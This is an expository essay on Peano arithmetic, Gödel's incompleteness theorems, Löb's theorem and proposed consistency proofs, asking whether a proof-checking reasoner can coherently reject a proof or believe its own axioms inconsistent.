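# Can a mind that verifies arithmetic be made to reject a proof? Consistency, logical omniscience and self-trust

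## What do proof, truth and consistency mean in arithmetic?

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The axioms describe addition and multiplication and include the principle of induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas that a simple program can check line by line. Because the rules are this explicit, logicians have used PA since the 1930s to study what a system of reasoning can establish about its own proofs. Philosophers have used the results to ask how far a reasoner should trust its own deductions.

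Suppose a reasoner that can check proofs in PA believes an arithmetical statement P, and is then shown a proof of ¬P (not-P). Can it treat the proof as a mistake? That could mean at least three things. The reasoner might agree that the proof exists and follows the rules, but still not believe ¬P. It might check the proof, find every step correct, and still deny that it is a proof. Or it might agree that a correct proof would settle the matter, but suspect that it misread a line or missed an error when checking this one.

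Doubting the check is ordinary mathematical practice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Incompleteness ex machina*, puts his confidence that e + π is irrational at perhaps 99.99999%, so high that a proof would barely raise it, because the proof might contain an undetected error. A case similar to the reasoner's arose in 2011, when the mathematician Edward Nelson announced a proof that PA is inconsistent. In the online discussion *Edward Nelson claims proof of inconsistency in Peano Arithmetic*, one commenter put the chance that PA is consistent at about 0.995, little changed from before the news. Whether a reasoner can make the other two responses depends on what a proof in PA is.

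### The axioms and a short proof

PA has a symbol for zero and a mark ′ for "the successor of", so 0′ is one, 0″ is two, and so on. The other axioms use these symbols with + and ×, and each holds for all numbers x and y.

| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Zero is not a successor | ¬(x′ = 0) |
| Numbers with the same successor are equal | x′ = y′ → x = y |
| Adding zero changes nothing | x + 0 = x |
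| Adding the successor of y gives the successor of x + y | x + y′ = (x + y)′ |
| Multiplying by zero gives zero | x × 0 = 0 |
| Multiplying by the successor of y adds one more x | x × y′ = (x × y) + x |
| Induction: if 0 has a property, and x′ has it whenever x does, then every number has it | φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x′)) → ∀x φ(x) |

The induction row stands for infinitely many axioms, one for each formula φ(x) of the language, but a machine can easily check whether a given formula is one of them. If we drop induction and add the axiom that every number except zero is a successor, we get a much weaker system called Robinson arithmetic, or Q. *Provability Logic* leaves Q's extra axiom out of PA because it follows from induction. In Wolchover's *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, the logician Juliette Kennedy calls the Peano axioms "blindingly obvious", and few mathematicians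 would disagree.

Here is the proof that 1 + 1 = 2, with the routine logical steps compressed:

1. 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, from the axiom x + y′ = (x + y)′ with 0′ for x and 0 for y.
2. 0′ + 0 = 0′, from the axiom x + 0 = x with 0′ for x.
3. 0′ + 0′ = 0″, putting 0′ for 0′ + 0 in line 1.

Induction can prove that a claim, such as 0 + x = x, holds for every number. This claim holds for 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. If it holds for x, then 0 + x′ = (0 + x)′ = x′, so it also holds for x′. By induction, it holds for every number. Without induction, Q can prove each case, such as 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1, but not the general statement.

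### Proofs as numbers

The formulas of PA are about numbers, so none of them can refer directly to a proof. Kurt Gödel got around this by giving every formula and every proof its own number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* sets out one version. Each symbol gets a number: 1 for 0, 2 for ′, 5 for =, 9 for ¬, and so on. The code for a string of symbols is a product of primes, with the first prime raised to the first symbol's number, the second prime to the second symbol's, and so on. The formula 0 = 0 has the symbol numbers 1, 5, 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2,430. Factorising a code recovers the symbols. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², so it codes 0′.

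This coding turns facts about formulas into facts about numbers. Under the same scheme, a formula begins with ¬ exactly when 2⁹ divides its code and 2¹⁰ does not. A Hamilton College handout, *Godels Incompleteness Theorems Worksheet*, uses a scheme in which the same property becomes "divisible by 2, but not by 4". To code a whole proof, one can apply the prime trick again to the codes of its lines. If the first line is 0 = 0, the code of the proof is a multiple of 2 to the power 2,430, which has more than 700 digits. Nobody computes with these numbers, but the coding matters because a machine could convert a proof to its code and back.

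So a machine can check whether n codes a proof of P. It factorises n to recover the list of formulas, then checks that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule such as modus ponens (from A and A → B, infer B), and that the last line is P. This procedure always stops with a yes or a no. The arithmetical formula Prf(n, P) expresses this check, and the provability predicate Prov(P) is the formula "there is an n such that Prf(n, P)". A machine that tries n = 0, 1, 2 and so on will find a proof of P if there is one, but will otherwise run forever, and no procedure correctly decides, for every P, whether a proof exists.

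PA can also check proofs. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff 2024) argues that the whole subject is more about computation than about arithmetic, and shows that PA can represent every computable function. Proof-checking is computable, so PA proves Prf(n, P) if n codes a proof of P, and ¬Prf(n, P) if it does not.

Suppose a reasoner that accepts PA has inspected a proof of ¬P, and n codes that proof. PA proves Prf(n, ¬P) by a finite calculation, so the reasoner contradicts itself if it asserts ¬Prf(n, ¬P).

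It is also hard to accept the proof without accepting its conclusion. Every line of the proof is an axiom or follows by a rule, so a reasoner that believes the axioms and applies the rules will reach ¬P itself. To avoid this, it has to drop an axiom or a rule, or stop before the end of the proof. A reasoner that has learned only that a proof exists, without having the proof, can more easily avoid concluding ¬P. It believes Prov(¬P), but to conclude ¬P it also needs Prov(¬P) → ¬P, an instance of the reflection principle. Much of the difficulty is whether a reasoner can have that principle for its own proofs.

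Doubting the check means doubting whether the process the reasoner ran on the page was the one that Prf describes. This doubt concerns the reasoner and is not a claim of arithmetic.

### What a search can confirm and what it can only refute

The difference between Prf and Prov is an example of a more general difference between kinds of statement. A Σ1 sentence (read "sigma-one") has the form "there is a number x such that A(x)", where every "for all" or "there is" inside A ranges only up to a stated limit, so checking A for a particular number takes finitely many steps. For example, the sentence "some number is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways" can be proved by searching through the numbers until we reach 1,729, which is both 1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³.

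A Π1 sentence ("pi-one") has the form "for every number x, A(x)", with the same restriction on A. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a Π1 sentence. A single even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes would refute it, but checking even numbers one by one can't establish it, since there are always more to check. A proof can cover every number, as the induction on 0 + x = x did. The negation of a Π1 sentence is a Σ1 sentence, and vice versa.

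PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. If "there is an x such that A(x)" is true, some number n makes it true, and PA can verify A(n) by calculation. PA can calculate any sum or product from the axioms for + and ×, and it can prove that two different values are unequal from the two successor axioms. For example, 0″ = 0′ would imply 0′ = 0, but zero is not a successor. A claim about all numbers below 12 reduces to twelve separate claims. Once PA has proved A(n), it can derive the existence statement in one step. None of this requires induction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes the equivalent fact that Q, which lacks induction, can already refute false universal sentences of this kind.

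Prov(P) is a Σ1 sentence, because it means that some number has a checkable property. So whenever P has a proof in PA, PA also proves Prov(P). The reverse needs an assumption about PA, because nothing said so far rules out PA proving a false Σ1 sentence, one where no number has the property.

### Consistency, soundness and independence

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement in its language. PA is therefore consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1, and the formula Con(PA) is ¬Prov(0 = 1). It states that for every n, n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Like Goldbach's conjecture, it is a Π1 sentence, so a search through the numbers could refute it but never confirm it.

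Suppose a reasoner believes P and is shown a purported proof of ¬P in PA. If it believes P because of a proof in PA, and PA is consistent, then PA has no proof of ¬P, and whatever the reasoner is shown will fail a correct check. If both proofs pass a correct check, PA is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. The reasoner may instead believe P on other grounds, such as having tested Goldbach's conjecture on a great many even numbers. Then a proof of ¬P gives it new information, and the sensible response is to change its mind. It may even be able to confirm ¬P by searching for a counterexample, since ¬P is here a Σ1 sentence. If ¬P is true, some even number violates the conjecture, and a long enough search will find it even if the proof doesn't name it.

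A system is sound if it proves only statements that are true of the ordinary natural numbers. A sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. But a consistent system can be unsound. For example, if PA is consistent, adding ¬Con(PA) as an axiom gives another consistent system, and that system proves ¬Con(PA), which is false.

A statement is independent of a system if the system neither proves nor refutes it. Any Π1 sentence that is independent of PA is true. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture were false, PA would refute it by proving that a particular even number is a counterexample. So a proof that the conjecture is independent of PA would also show that it is true.

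### Gödel's two theorems

In 1931 Gödel showed, in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*, that systems of this sort always leave some statements undecided. In its modern form, the first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic (Q is enough) and whose axioms a machine can recognise. Any such system has sentences that it neither proves nor refutes.

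Gödel's original proof of incompleteness assumed ω-consistency, a stronger condition than consistency. A system violates it when, for some formula A(x), the system refutes each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, yet proves that some x satisfies A. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser proved incompleteness assuming only consistency.

The arithmetic condition matters because the theory of addition alone, without multiplication, is complete, meaning that it settles every statement in its own language, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Adding axioms to PA doesn't make it complete, because the enlarged system meets the same conditions and has undecided sentences of its own. But a sentence is undecided only relative to a particular system, and any unprovable statement becomes provable if one takes it as an axiom. The logician Rachael Alvir reminds Wolchover that Gödel made the same point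 about relativity to a system in the 1931 paper.

Gödel constructed a Π1 sentence, usually called G, for a given system. The system proves that G is equivalent to the statement that G has no proof in that system. If PA is consistent, the G for PA is true and PA does not prove it.

A model of PA is any collection of objects, with its own zero, successor, addition and multiplication, in which all the axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are the intended model. Whatever PA proves is true in every model, and by Gödel's completeness theorem, whatever is true in every model has a proof in PA. If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove G, so G is false in some model. In that model, some object satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of G". This object can't be an ordinary number, because PA proves of each ordinary number that it doesn't code a proof of G, and whatever PA proves is true in the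 model. It is therefore an extra element, larger than every ordinary number, called a nonstandard number. The "proof" it codes is not a list that anyone could write down. Any proof that a reasoner actually has is coded by an ordinary number.

If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). This is the second incompleteness theorem, and it holds for any consistent system with recognisable axioms and somewhat more arithmetic than Q (the standard proofs need roughly Q plus induction for Σ1 formulas). The theorem leaves open whether other systems can prove Con(PA). The usual axioms of set theory do, though they can't prove their own consistency if they are consistent.

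## Why can Peano arithmetic not prove its own consistency?

The standard proof uses only three facts about the formula Prov. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first set out conditions of this kind in a 1939 textbook, and Martin Löb later simplified them. Here A and B stand for any sentences of arithmetic.

| Name | Condition | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | If PA proves A, then PA proves Prov(A) | Whenever A has a proof, PA can confirm that it has one |
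| Joining | PA proves Prov(A → B) → (Prov(A) → Prov(B)) | PA proves that a proof of A → B and a proof of A together yield a proof of B |
| Formalised checking | PA proves Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)) | PA proves that if A has a proof, PA can confirm that it has one |

Checking holds because Prov(A) is a Σ1 sentence, and PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. Joining holds because we can write the proof of A → B after the proof of A and add B as a last line, and PA can prove that this always works. Formalised checking takes much more work, because we have to carry out the argument for Checking inside PA. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* omits this argument, which it estimates would take about a dozen pages. The three conditions don't uniquely define provability, because the formula "x codes a sentence" also satisfies them.

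### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to the statement that G has no proof in PA, and PA doesn't prove G if PA is consistent. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is instead equivalent to Prov(H), the statement that H has a proof in PA. Löb showed in 1955 that it does. He proved more generally that if PA proves Prov(P) → P, then PA proves P.

The proof needs a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to Prov(L) → P. The construction uses an operation that takes a formula with one free variable and replaces that variable with the formula's own code number. A machine can do this, so PA can express it. Let F(x) be the formula "if PA proves the result of this operation on formula number x, then P", and let f be the code number of F(x). L is the sentence F(f). Written out, L is "if PA proves the result of this operation on formula number f, then P". The result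 of the operation on formula number f is F(f), which is L itself. Logicians call the general method the diagonal lemma, and it also produces G and H.

Now suppose that PA proves Prov(P) → P. Then PA proves each of these lines:

1. L → (Prov(L) → P), from the construction of L.
2. Prov(L → (Prov(L) → P)), from line 1 by Checking.
3. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → P), from line 2 by Joining.
4. Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(P)), from line 3 by Joining.
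5. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)), by Formalised checking.
6. Prov(L) → Prov(P), from lines 4 and 5.
7. Prov(P) → P, which we supposed.
8. Prov(L) → P, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, from line 8 and the construction of L.
10. Prov(L), from line 9 by Checking.
11. P, from lines 8 and 10.

The argument resembles Curry's paradox, in which S is the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". If we assume that S is true, then what S states holds, so Santa Claus exists. This proves that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. That is what S states, so S is true and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". The step from "this statement is provable" to the statement itself is not automatic, so line 7 has to supply it.

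### The second incompleteness theorem

PA refutes 0 = 1, so in PA the sentence Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to ¬Prov(0 = 1), which is Con(PA). If PA proved Con(PA), it would prove Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove Con(PA).

Gödel's 1931 outline used the sentence G. PA proves that if PA is consistent, then G has no proof in PA. "G has no proof in PA" is equivalent in PA to G itself, so a proof of Con(PA) would give a proof of G. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove G, and therefore cannot prove Con(PA).

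A proof of Con(PA) in PA would have been little comfort, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. The mathematician Timothy Chow makes the same point in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*: someone who doubts a system won't stop doubting it because it proves its own consistency. The theorem was a more serious problem for Hilbert's plan to prove strong systems consistent in a much weaker one that treats proofs as finite strings of symbols. If PA doesn't prove Con(PA), neither does any system whose theorems are all theorems of PA.

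### Which of its own proofs can PA vouch for?

A reasoner that trusted its own proofs would want the reflection principle, Prov(P) → P ("if PA proves P, then P is true"), for every P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only for statements it already proves, where the reasoner doesn't need it. PA proves it for 1 + 1 = 2, because any conditional with a provable conclusion is provable. PA proves it for Goldbach's conjecture only if PA proves the conjecture itself.

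A reasoner that actually has a proof is in a different position, because PA proves Prf(n, P) → P for any particular number n and sentence P. If n codes a proof of P, then PA proves P, and so proves the conditional. If n doesn't, PA proves ¬Prf(n, P) by calculation, which also implies the conditional. Gödel noticed this in 1938, and logicians call it explicit reflection. If PA doesn't prove P, it can't combine these cases into "for every n, if n codes a proof of P, then P", because that is equivalent to Prov(P) → P.

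If PA is consistent, a reasoner that has proved P in PA and learns only that a proof of ¬P exists can't derive ¬P from this within PA. To do so, it would need PA to prove Prov(¬P) → ¬P, and by Löb's theorem PA would then prove ¬P as well as P. If the reasoner had the proof itself, it could derive ¬P by explicit reflection.

### Adding the missing axiom

If PA cannot prove Con(PA), we can add it as an axiom. The resulting system, PA₁, is stronger than PA because it proves Con(PA) and also Prov(P) → P whenever P is a Π1 sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture were false, PA would refute it with a counterexample. PA could then prove the conjecture only if PA were inconsistent, which the new axiom rules out.

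But Prov refers to proofs from the old axioms. Proofs in PA₁ may use the new axiom, so they need a new predicate, Prov₁, which satisfies the same three conditions for PA₁. If PA₁ is consistent, it doesn't prove ¬Prov₁(0 = 1). We can add that sentence to get PA₂, and so on. Combining all these systems gives PA^ω, whose axioms a machine can still recognise, so PA^ω doesn't prove its own consistency either. *The Unprovability of Consistency* describes the same sequence of systems starting from the axioms of set theory, where one can continue past ω, through further infinite ordinals, until the language can no longer describe the combined system.

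Every system in the tower is sound if PA is, so anyone who believes that PA is sound has reason to accept them all. Gödel concluded from this, in a 1951 lecture, that no one can consistently claim to see with mathematical certainty that certain axioms are all correct and that they contain all of mathematics. Someone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, and because their consistency doesn't follow from the axioms, the axioms don't contain all of mathematics.

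Adding an axiom about the enlarged system itself might let us skip the tower. In a post of 19 August 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, discussed systems that trust their own proofs. A later notice, *[SEQ RERUN] You Provably Can’t Trust Yourself*, summarizes the post's lesson as that we should trust thoughts because trustworthy rules generated them, not merely because we think them. The logician Robert Solovay replied on the website LessWrong with a theory that does prove its own consistency.

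Solovay used the diagonal lemma to find a sentence Φ that PA proves equivalent to "T is consistent", where T is PA with Φ added. T proves Φ, so it proves its own consistency, and by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. Solovay remarked that the inconsistency isn't obvious from looking at T.

Adding Φ to PA produces a contradiction because PA already proves ¬Φ. PA with Φ added is consistent exactly when PA doesn't prove ¬Φ. So PA proves that Φ is equivalent to ¬Prov(¬Φ), and therefore that ¬Φ is equivalent to Prov(¬Φ). That makes ¬Φ a Henkin sentence, so PA proves it by Löb's theorem. Adding Con(PA) instead is safe if PA is sound, because Con(PA) concerns only PA itself.

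### Gentzen's proof

Mathematicians have proofs that PA is consistent. The simplest shows in set theory that the natural numbers satisfy all the axioms, which they couldn't do if the axioms contradicted each other. This assumes that infinite sets exist and that every sentence of arithmetic is either true or false of the natural numbers. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen found a proof that assumes much less. As Chow explains, it needs only primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a restricted system that doesn't refer to infinite sets, and one further principle about descending sequences.

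Chow states the principle using nested lists. The empty list () is the smallest. Next come (()), ((), ()) and so on, which behave like 1, 2 and the later whole numbers. The list ((())) is larger than all of these. At the first place where two lists differ, the list with the larger entry is larger. If one list ends before they differ, it is the smaller. The entries of an allowed list must never increase from left to right, and each entry must itself be an allowed list. These lists represent the ordinals below the infinite ordinal ε₀.

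The principle is that if a program outputs one such list after another and never goes up, its outputs eventually stop changing. Suppose the program starts at ((())). It might then go down to a list of a million empty lists, after which it can go down only a million more times. That first step could instead have led to a list of a trillion, so we can't say in advance how long the descent will take, but it has to end. More deeply nested lists allow much longer descents. Textbooks usually state the assumption as induction up to ε₀, which says that if a property holds for an ordinal whenever it holds for all smaller ones, it holds for every ordinal below ε₀. Gentzen needs this only for properties that a program can check.

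Chow sketches Gentzen's consistency proof as a game played with a finite collection of sentences on a board. The player wins when one of them is a true equation such as 1 + 1 = 2. On each move, the player points to a sentence. If it is "A or B", the player adds one of the two to the board. If it is "there is an x such that A(x)", the player chooses a number and adds that case. If it is "A and B" or "for every x, A(x)", an opponent chooses the part or case, which replaces the sentence. Gentzen's argument goes through a PA proof step by step and builds a winning strategy for whatever it proves. The ordinals measure how much of the game remains, and the descent principle guarantees that play ends. No winning strategy exists for 0 = 1, because it is a false equation with no parts to choose from, so PA doesn't prove it.

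Gentzen's proof doesn't conflict with the second incompleteness theorem, because PA doesn't prove the descent principle. PA proves it for each fixed depth of nesting, but not for all depths at once. PRA with the descent principle proves Con(PA), which PA doesn't, but it lacks PA's induction for complicated formulas. Neither system contains the other, so Gentzen isn't simply assuming something stronger than PA.

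In a 2010 lecture, the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky objected that Gentzen could justify the descent principle only by calling it self-evident, since the usual induction techniques don't prove it. Chow replies that Gentzen did argue for it, using an induction on the depth of nesting that is ordinary by mathematical standards, and that anyone who rejects this argument must also doubt many routine proofs. I think Chow is right about what mathematicians ordinarily accept, but a reasoner that accepts only PA can't use Gentzen's consistency proof unless it accepts the descent principle on other grounds.

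### Willard's weak systems

Dan Willard took the opposite approach and weakened the arithmetic until a system could safely contain the axiom "this system is consistent". His systems take subtraction and division as basic and define addition and multiplication from them. They can confirm that 3 × 4 = 12 by dividing 12 by 4, but they can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

This undermines the usual argument for Joining. To join two proofs, we need a number that codes the combined proof, and even with an economical coding, this number is roughly as large as the product of the two proofs' codes. So a system that can't prove that products always exist can't prove that the combined proof exists.

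Some of Willard's systems prove that any two numbers have a sum, but their consistency axiom covers only proofs by semantic tableau. A tableau breaks the negation of a statement into parts until every branch contains a contradiction, and it doesn't use modus ponens. Stronger systems can't avoid some such restriction, because Pavel Pudlák showed that no consistent extension of Robinson arithmetic proves that ordinary proofs from its own axioms never reach 0 = 1.

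These systems can be quite rich in other respects, since any true Π1 sentence can be added as an axiom without making them inconsistent. But Willard added the self-referring axiom himself, and the evidence that it doesn't cause an inconsistency comes from a proof in ordinary arithmetic. A reasoner that accepts PA can't adopt this solution, because PA's axioms already guarantee that any two numbers have a product.

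### Artemov's scheme

The logician Sergei Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that it makes consistency unprovable. He first argued this in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). In his view, Hilbert understood consistency as a series of claims: the number 0 doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1, nor does the number 1, and so on. Con(PA) replaces the series with one sentence about every x, and in some models of PA the values of x include nonstandard numbers, which don't code real proofs. His *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) defends the claim in its title. If PA is consistent, it proves every member of the series by calculation, so adding the whole series to PA yields no new theorems, while adding Con(PA) gives a stronger system.

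Proving a series of claims takes more than proving each one separately. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, requires a program, which he calls a selector, that takes any n and outputs a PA proof of the claim about n, and a single PA proof that the selector always succeeds.

The tower of consistency axioms gives an easy example, which M. Vardi put to Artemov as a puzzle in 2021. Any proof in PA^ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in one of the systems PA₀ (which is PA), PA₁, PA₂ and so on. The consistency of that system is an axiom of PA^ω, so the proof doesn't end in 0 = 1. Artemov accepts this argument as a proof, in PA^ω, that PA^ω is consistent. It deals with every proof in PA^ω, but it doesn't derive the single consistency sentence, which Gödel's theorem shows PA^ω can't prove.

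The natural argument for PA's consistency is that its axioms are true, its rules preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is false. No formula of PA defines truth for all of PA's sentences, but for each level of complexity there is a formula that defines truth for sentences up to that level. Given a proof D, Artemov's selector finds a level high enough to cover every line of D, then constructs a PA proof that every line is true by that level's definition and that 0 = 1 is not. PA proves that the selector works for every D.

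So PA proves that for every x, PA proves that x doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1. The slides *serial discussion* object that this is a different claim from consistency, and that getting from "PA proves that x doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1" to "x doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1" requires reflection, which PA lacks. Artemov can answer that explicit reflection covers each actual number. For a given n, the selector outputs a particular proof, and PA can go from that proof to its conclusion. But PA could have reached that conclusion by calculation anyway, and a human reader could just look at the last line of the proof.

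Artemov's best argument comes from ordinary mathematics. Mathematicians regard "the product of two polynomials is a polynomial" as provable in PA, even though PA's variables range over numbers and each pair of polynomials needs its own proof. If selector proofs don't count, this fact isn't provable in PA either. That seems to me a good reason to say that PA proves such schemes, but a weaker reason to treat a proof of the consistency scheme as evidence of consistency.

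*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) considers claims about numbers that can be checked case by case. It shows that a system T has a selector proof of such a claim exactly when T proves that if T is consistent, then the claim holds for every number. When the claim is T's own consistency, this condition becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which every system proves. Even PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent has a selector proof of its own consistency, although it also proves that it is inconsistent. Gadsby leaves open whether Artemov is right about the meaning of consistency.

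Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, relies mainly on the informal argument behind the selector, which must be convincing mathematics. Formalising the argument in PA only confirms that it uses no outside assumptions. He requires a convincing argument because some selectors succeed by an obvious trick. One of them checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If n doesn't, the selector writes out the calculation showing this. If n does, the selector uses the contradiction to "prove" that n codes no such proof. PA verifies that this selector always succeeds, yet Artemov agrees that it doesn't show PA to be consistent.

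Artemov points out that defenders of Con(PA) also use informal judgement, since they have to reject contrived consistency formulas such as Rosser's, which PA does prove. But they only judge what a sentence means, and once they accept it as a statement of consistency, they can accept any proof of it. Artemov also has to judge each proof, because the same scheme has both genuine and fake proofs.

Critics on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list had raised related points. One message, *Forward*, said that replacing a consistency sentence with a weaker scheme was already well known. Another, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, called the resulting notion very weak and compared it to Rosser's. Artemov objected that this was only a technical notion, which he himself had found inadequate, and that his real proposal was different. The critic, who signs as Riki, replied that the real proposal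 was an informal proof of the informal version of the same notion.

In the later work, Artemov concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only consistency proofs that stay within a finite part of PA. If all the selector's proofs used axioms from one finite part, PA could prove that part reliable and then prove Con(PA). So a selector for PA's consistency must use more and more axioms as the proofs it examines become more complex.

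Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA₁. By Gadsby's result, such a proof would require PA to prove that if PA is consistent, then PA₁ is consistent. Since PA₁ has the consistency of PA as an axiom, PA₁ would then prove its own consistency.

Artemov thinks his result removes a supposed logical barrier to machines that verify their own reasoning. A machine could run his selector on each of its proofs. But Löb's theorem still applies, and the selector doesn't let PA prove any new instance of Prov(P) → P.

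## Can a consistent reasoner believe that its own axioms are inconsistent?

If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove Con(PA), so adding ¬Con(PA) to PA gives a consistent theory, T. A reasoner that uses T believes that both PA and T are inconsistent. For every sentence P it has proved, it also believes that PA contains a proof of ¬P, yet it continues to believe P.

### Believing P and "PA proves ¬P"

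Suppose T proved 0 = 1. Then PA alone would prove ¬Con(PA) → 0 = 1. PA refutes 0 = 1, so it would also prove Con(PA), and by the second incompleteness theorem PA would be inconsistent. Therefore, T is consistent if PA is.

T nevertheless proves that T is inconsistent. PA can prove that every PA proof is also a T proof, so it proves that if PA proves 0 = 1, then T does too. The axiom added to PA is equivalent to Prov(0 = 1), so T proves that T proves 0 = 1.

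Let P be any theorem of T, such as 1 + 1 = 2. The first three lines below are theorems of PA, and T adds the last two.

1. 0 = 1 → ¬P, because PA refutes 0 = 1.
2. Prov(0 = 1 → ¬P), from line 1 by Checking.
3. Prov(0 = 1) → Prov(¬P), from line 2 by Joining.
4. Prov(0 = 1), from the added axiom.
5. Prov(¬P), from lines 3 and 4.

So T proves P, the statement that 1 + 1 = 2, and also proves Prov(¬P), the statement that PA proves 1 + 1 ≠ 2. These would contradict each other only if T could infer ¬P from Prov(¬P). That inference needs the reflection principle Prov(¬P) → ¬P, which T refutes because it proves both Prov(¬P) and P.

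The five lines work for any sentence in place of ¬P, so T proves that PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, its negation, and everything else. Most people who hear that PA proves a sentence take this as a reason to believe it. A reasoner using T already believes that PA proves every sentence, so the mere fact that a proof exists gives it no reason to believe the sentence proved.

Oxford University Press' post *The consistency of inconsistency claims* describes an odd consequence of a consistent theory T proving its own inconsistency, ¬Con(T). Adding the true sentence Con(T) to T produces a contradiction, while adding the false sentence ¬Con(T) leaves it consistent. The post raises the question of whether it might sometimes be safer to believe that our scientific theories are inconsistent, since most of them are probably consistent but many will turn out to be false. Adding that belief to a theory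 only protects against one kind of contradiction. It can't make the theory more accurate, because if the theory is consistent, the added sentence is false, and if it is inconsistent, it already proves everything.

### Where is the proof of 0 = 1?

Suppose PA is consistent. Then no ordinary number n codes a PA proof of 0 = 1, and PA can prove this for each n by calculation. T therefore proves that 0 doesn't code such a proof, that 1 doesn't, and so on, but it also proves that some number does. This makes T ω-inconsistent, so it violates the condition Gödel assumed in his original incompleteness proof. No contradiction follows, because a proof has only finitely many lines and can't use all the refutations at once.

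Suppose a program tests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops if it finds the code of a PA proof of 0 = 1. T proves that the program stops, but for each specific number k, T also proves that the program is still running after k tests. A reasoner using T could therefore watch the program for a billion years and still expect it to stop, without seeing anything that contradicts T.

A theory is 1-consistent if every Σ1 sentence it proves is true. T is consistent but not 1-consistent. Artemov notes that we need to assume PA is 1-consistent to get from "PA proves that each sentence in a series has a PA proof" to "PA proves each sentence in the series". The corresponding step fails for T, because T proves that T proves 0 = 1 but doesn't prove 0 = 1.

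The same thing could happen with less artificial theories. Yan Sheng points out in *A Theory That Proves Its Own Inconsistency* that the usual axioms of set theory could be consistent and still prove that Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample when it has none. PA could fail in the same way if it were consistent but unsound. A reasoner that had tested the conjecture on many even numbers might then accept a PA proof of the conjecture's negation as correct, but still deny that any ordinary number was a counterexample. It would have to stop treating PA's axioms as truths about the ordinary numbers, because the rules of inference never lead from truths to a falsehood.

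### A model of T

Because T is consistent, it has a model, M, which contains all the ordinary numbers and a nonstandard number X that satisfies the formula "x codes a PA proof of 0 = 1". Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, imagines asking the axioms what X is. The axioms imply that X is greater than 10 to the power 500,000, because we could test every number up to that size and find no such proof. X + 1 is another nonstandard number. However many questions we ask, we never find an ordinary number equal to X, and we never find a contradiction in the axioms.

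We can still work out roughly what M looks like. PA proves that every number except zero has a predecessor, so M contains X − 1, X − 2 and so on. None of these is an ordinary number, since adding two ordinary numbers can't give X. So X belongs to a block of elements that runs endlessly in both directions, like the integers. 2X is in a later block, and an element about halfway between X and 2X is in a block between them. There is another block between any two. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that if M is countable, no program can compute its addition or its multiplication.

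A model can contain nonstandard numbers without making ¬Con(PA) true. *Nonstandard Arithmetic* (2020) mentions another way to get a model with nonstandard numbers, by adding to PA a new constant c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite selection of these axioms is true if c is a large enough ordinary number, so the whole set is consistent with PA and has a model. Con(PA) is true in some of these models and false in others.

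In *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) examines the list of axioms from which M's "proof" derives 0 = 1. If this were a finite list of real PA axioms, it would be true in M that the list is consistent, because PA proves the consistency of any finite list of its own axioms. So the list has a nonstandard code, and Pruss shows that it must contain an item whose code is also nonstandard. That item is infinitely long, so it isn't a formula and can't be an axiom of PA. Pruss concludes that the statement "PA is consistent" is true in the ordinary numbers but false in M partly because different things count as PA axioms in M.

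This explanation depends on PA having infinitely many axioms. For readers who doubt that PA is consistent, Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, suggested replacing PA with Robinson arithmetic, Q. Q + ¬Con(Q) is consistent but proves the falsehood that Q is inconsistent, and primitive recursive arithmetic is enough to show this. Q has a short, fixed list of axioms, so a model of Q + ¬Con(Q) can't contain nonstandard ones. Instead, it must contain something that counts in the model as a proof from Q's real axioms but isn't one. In both M and this model, infinitely long objects count as finite.

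### What happens when someone produces the proof?

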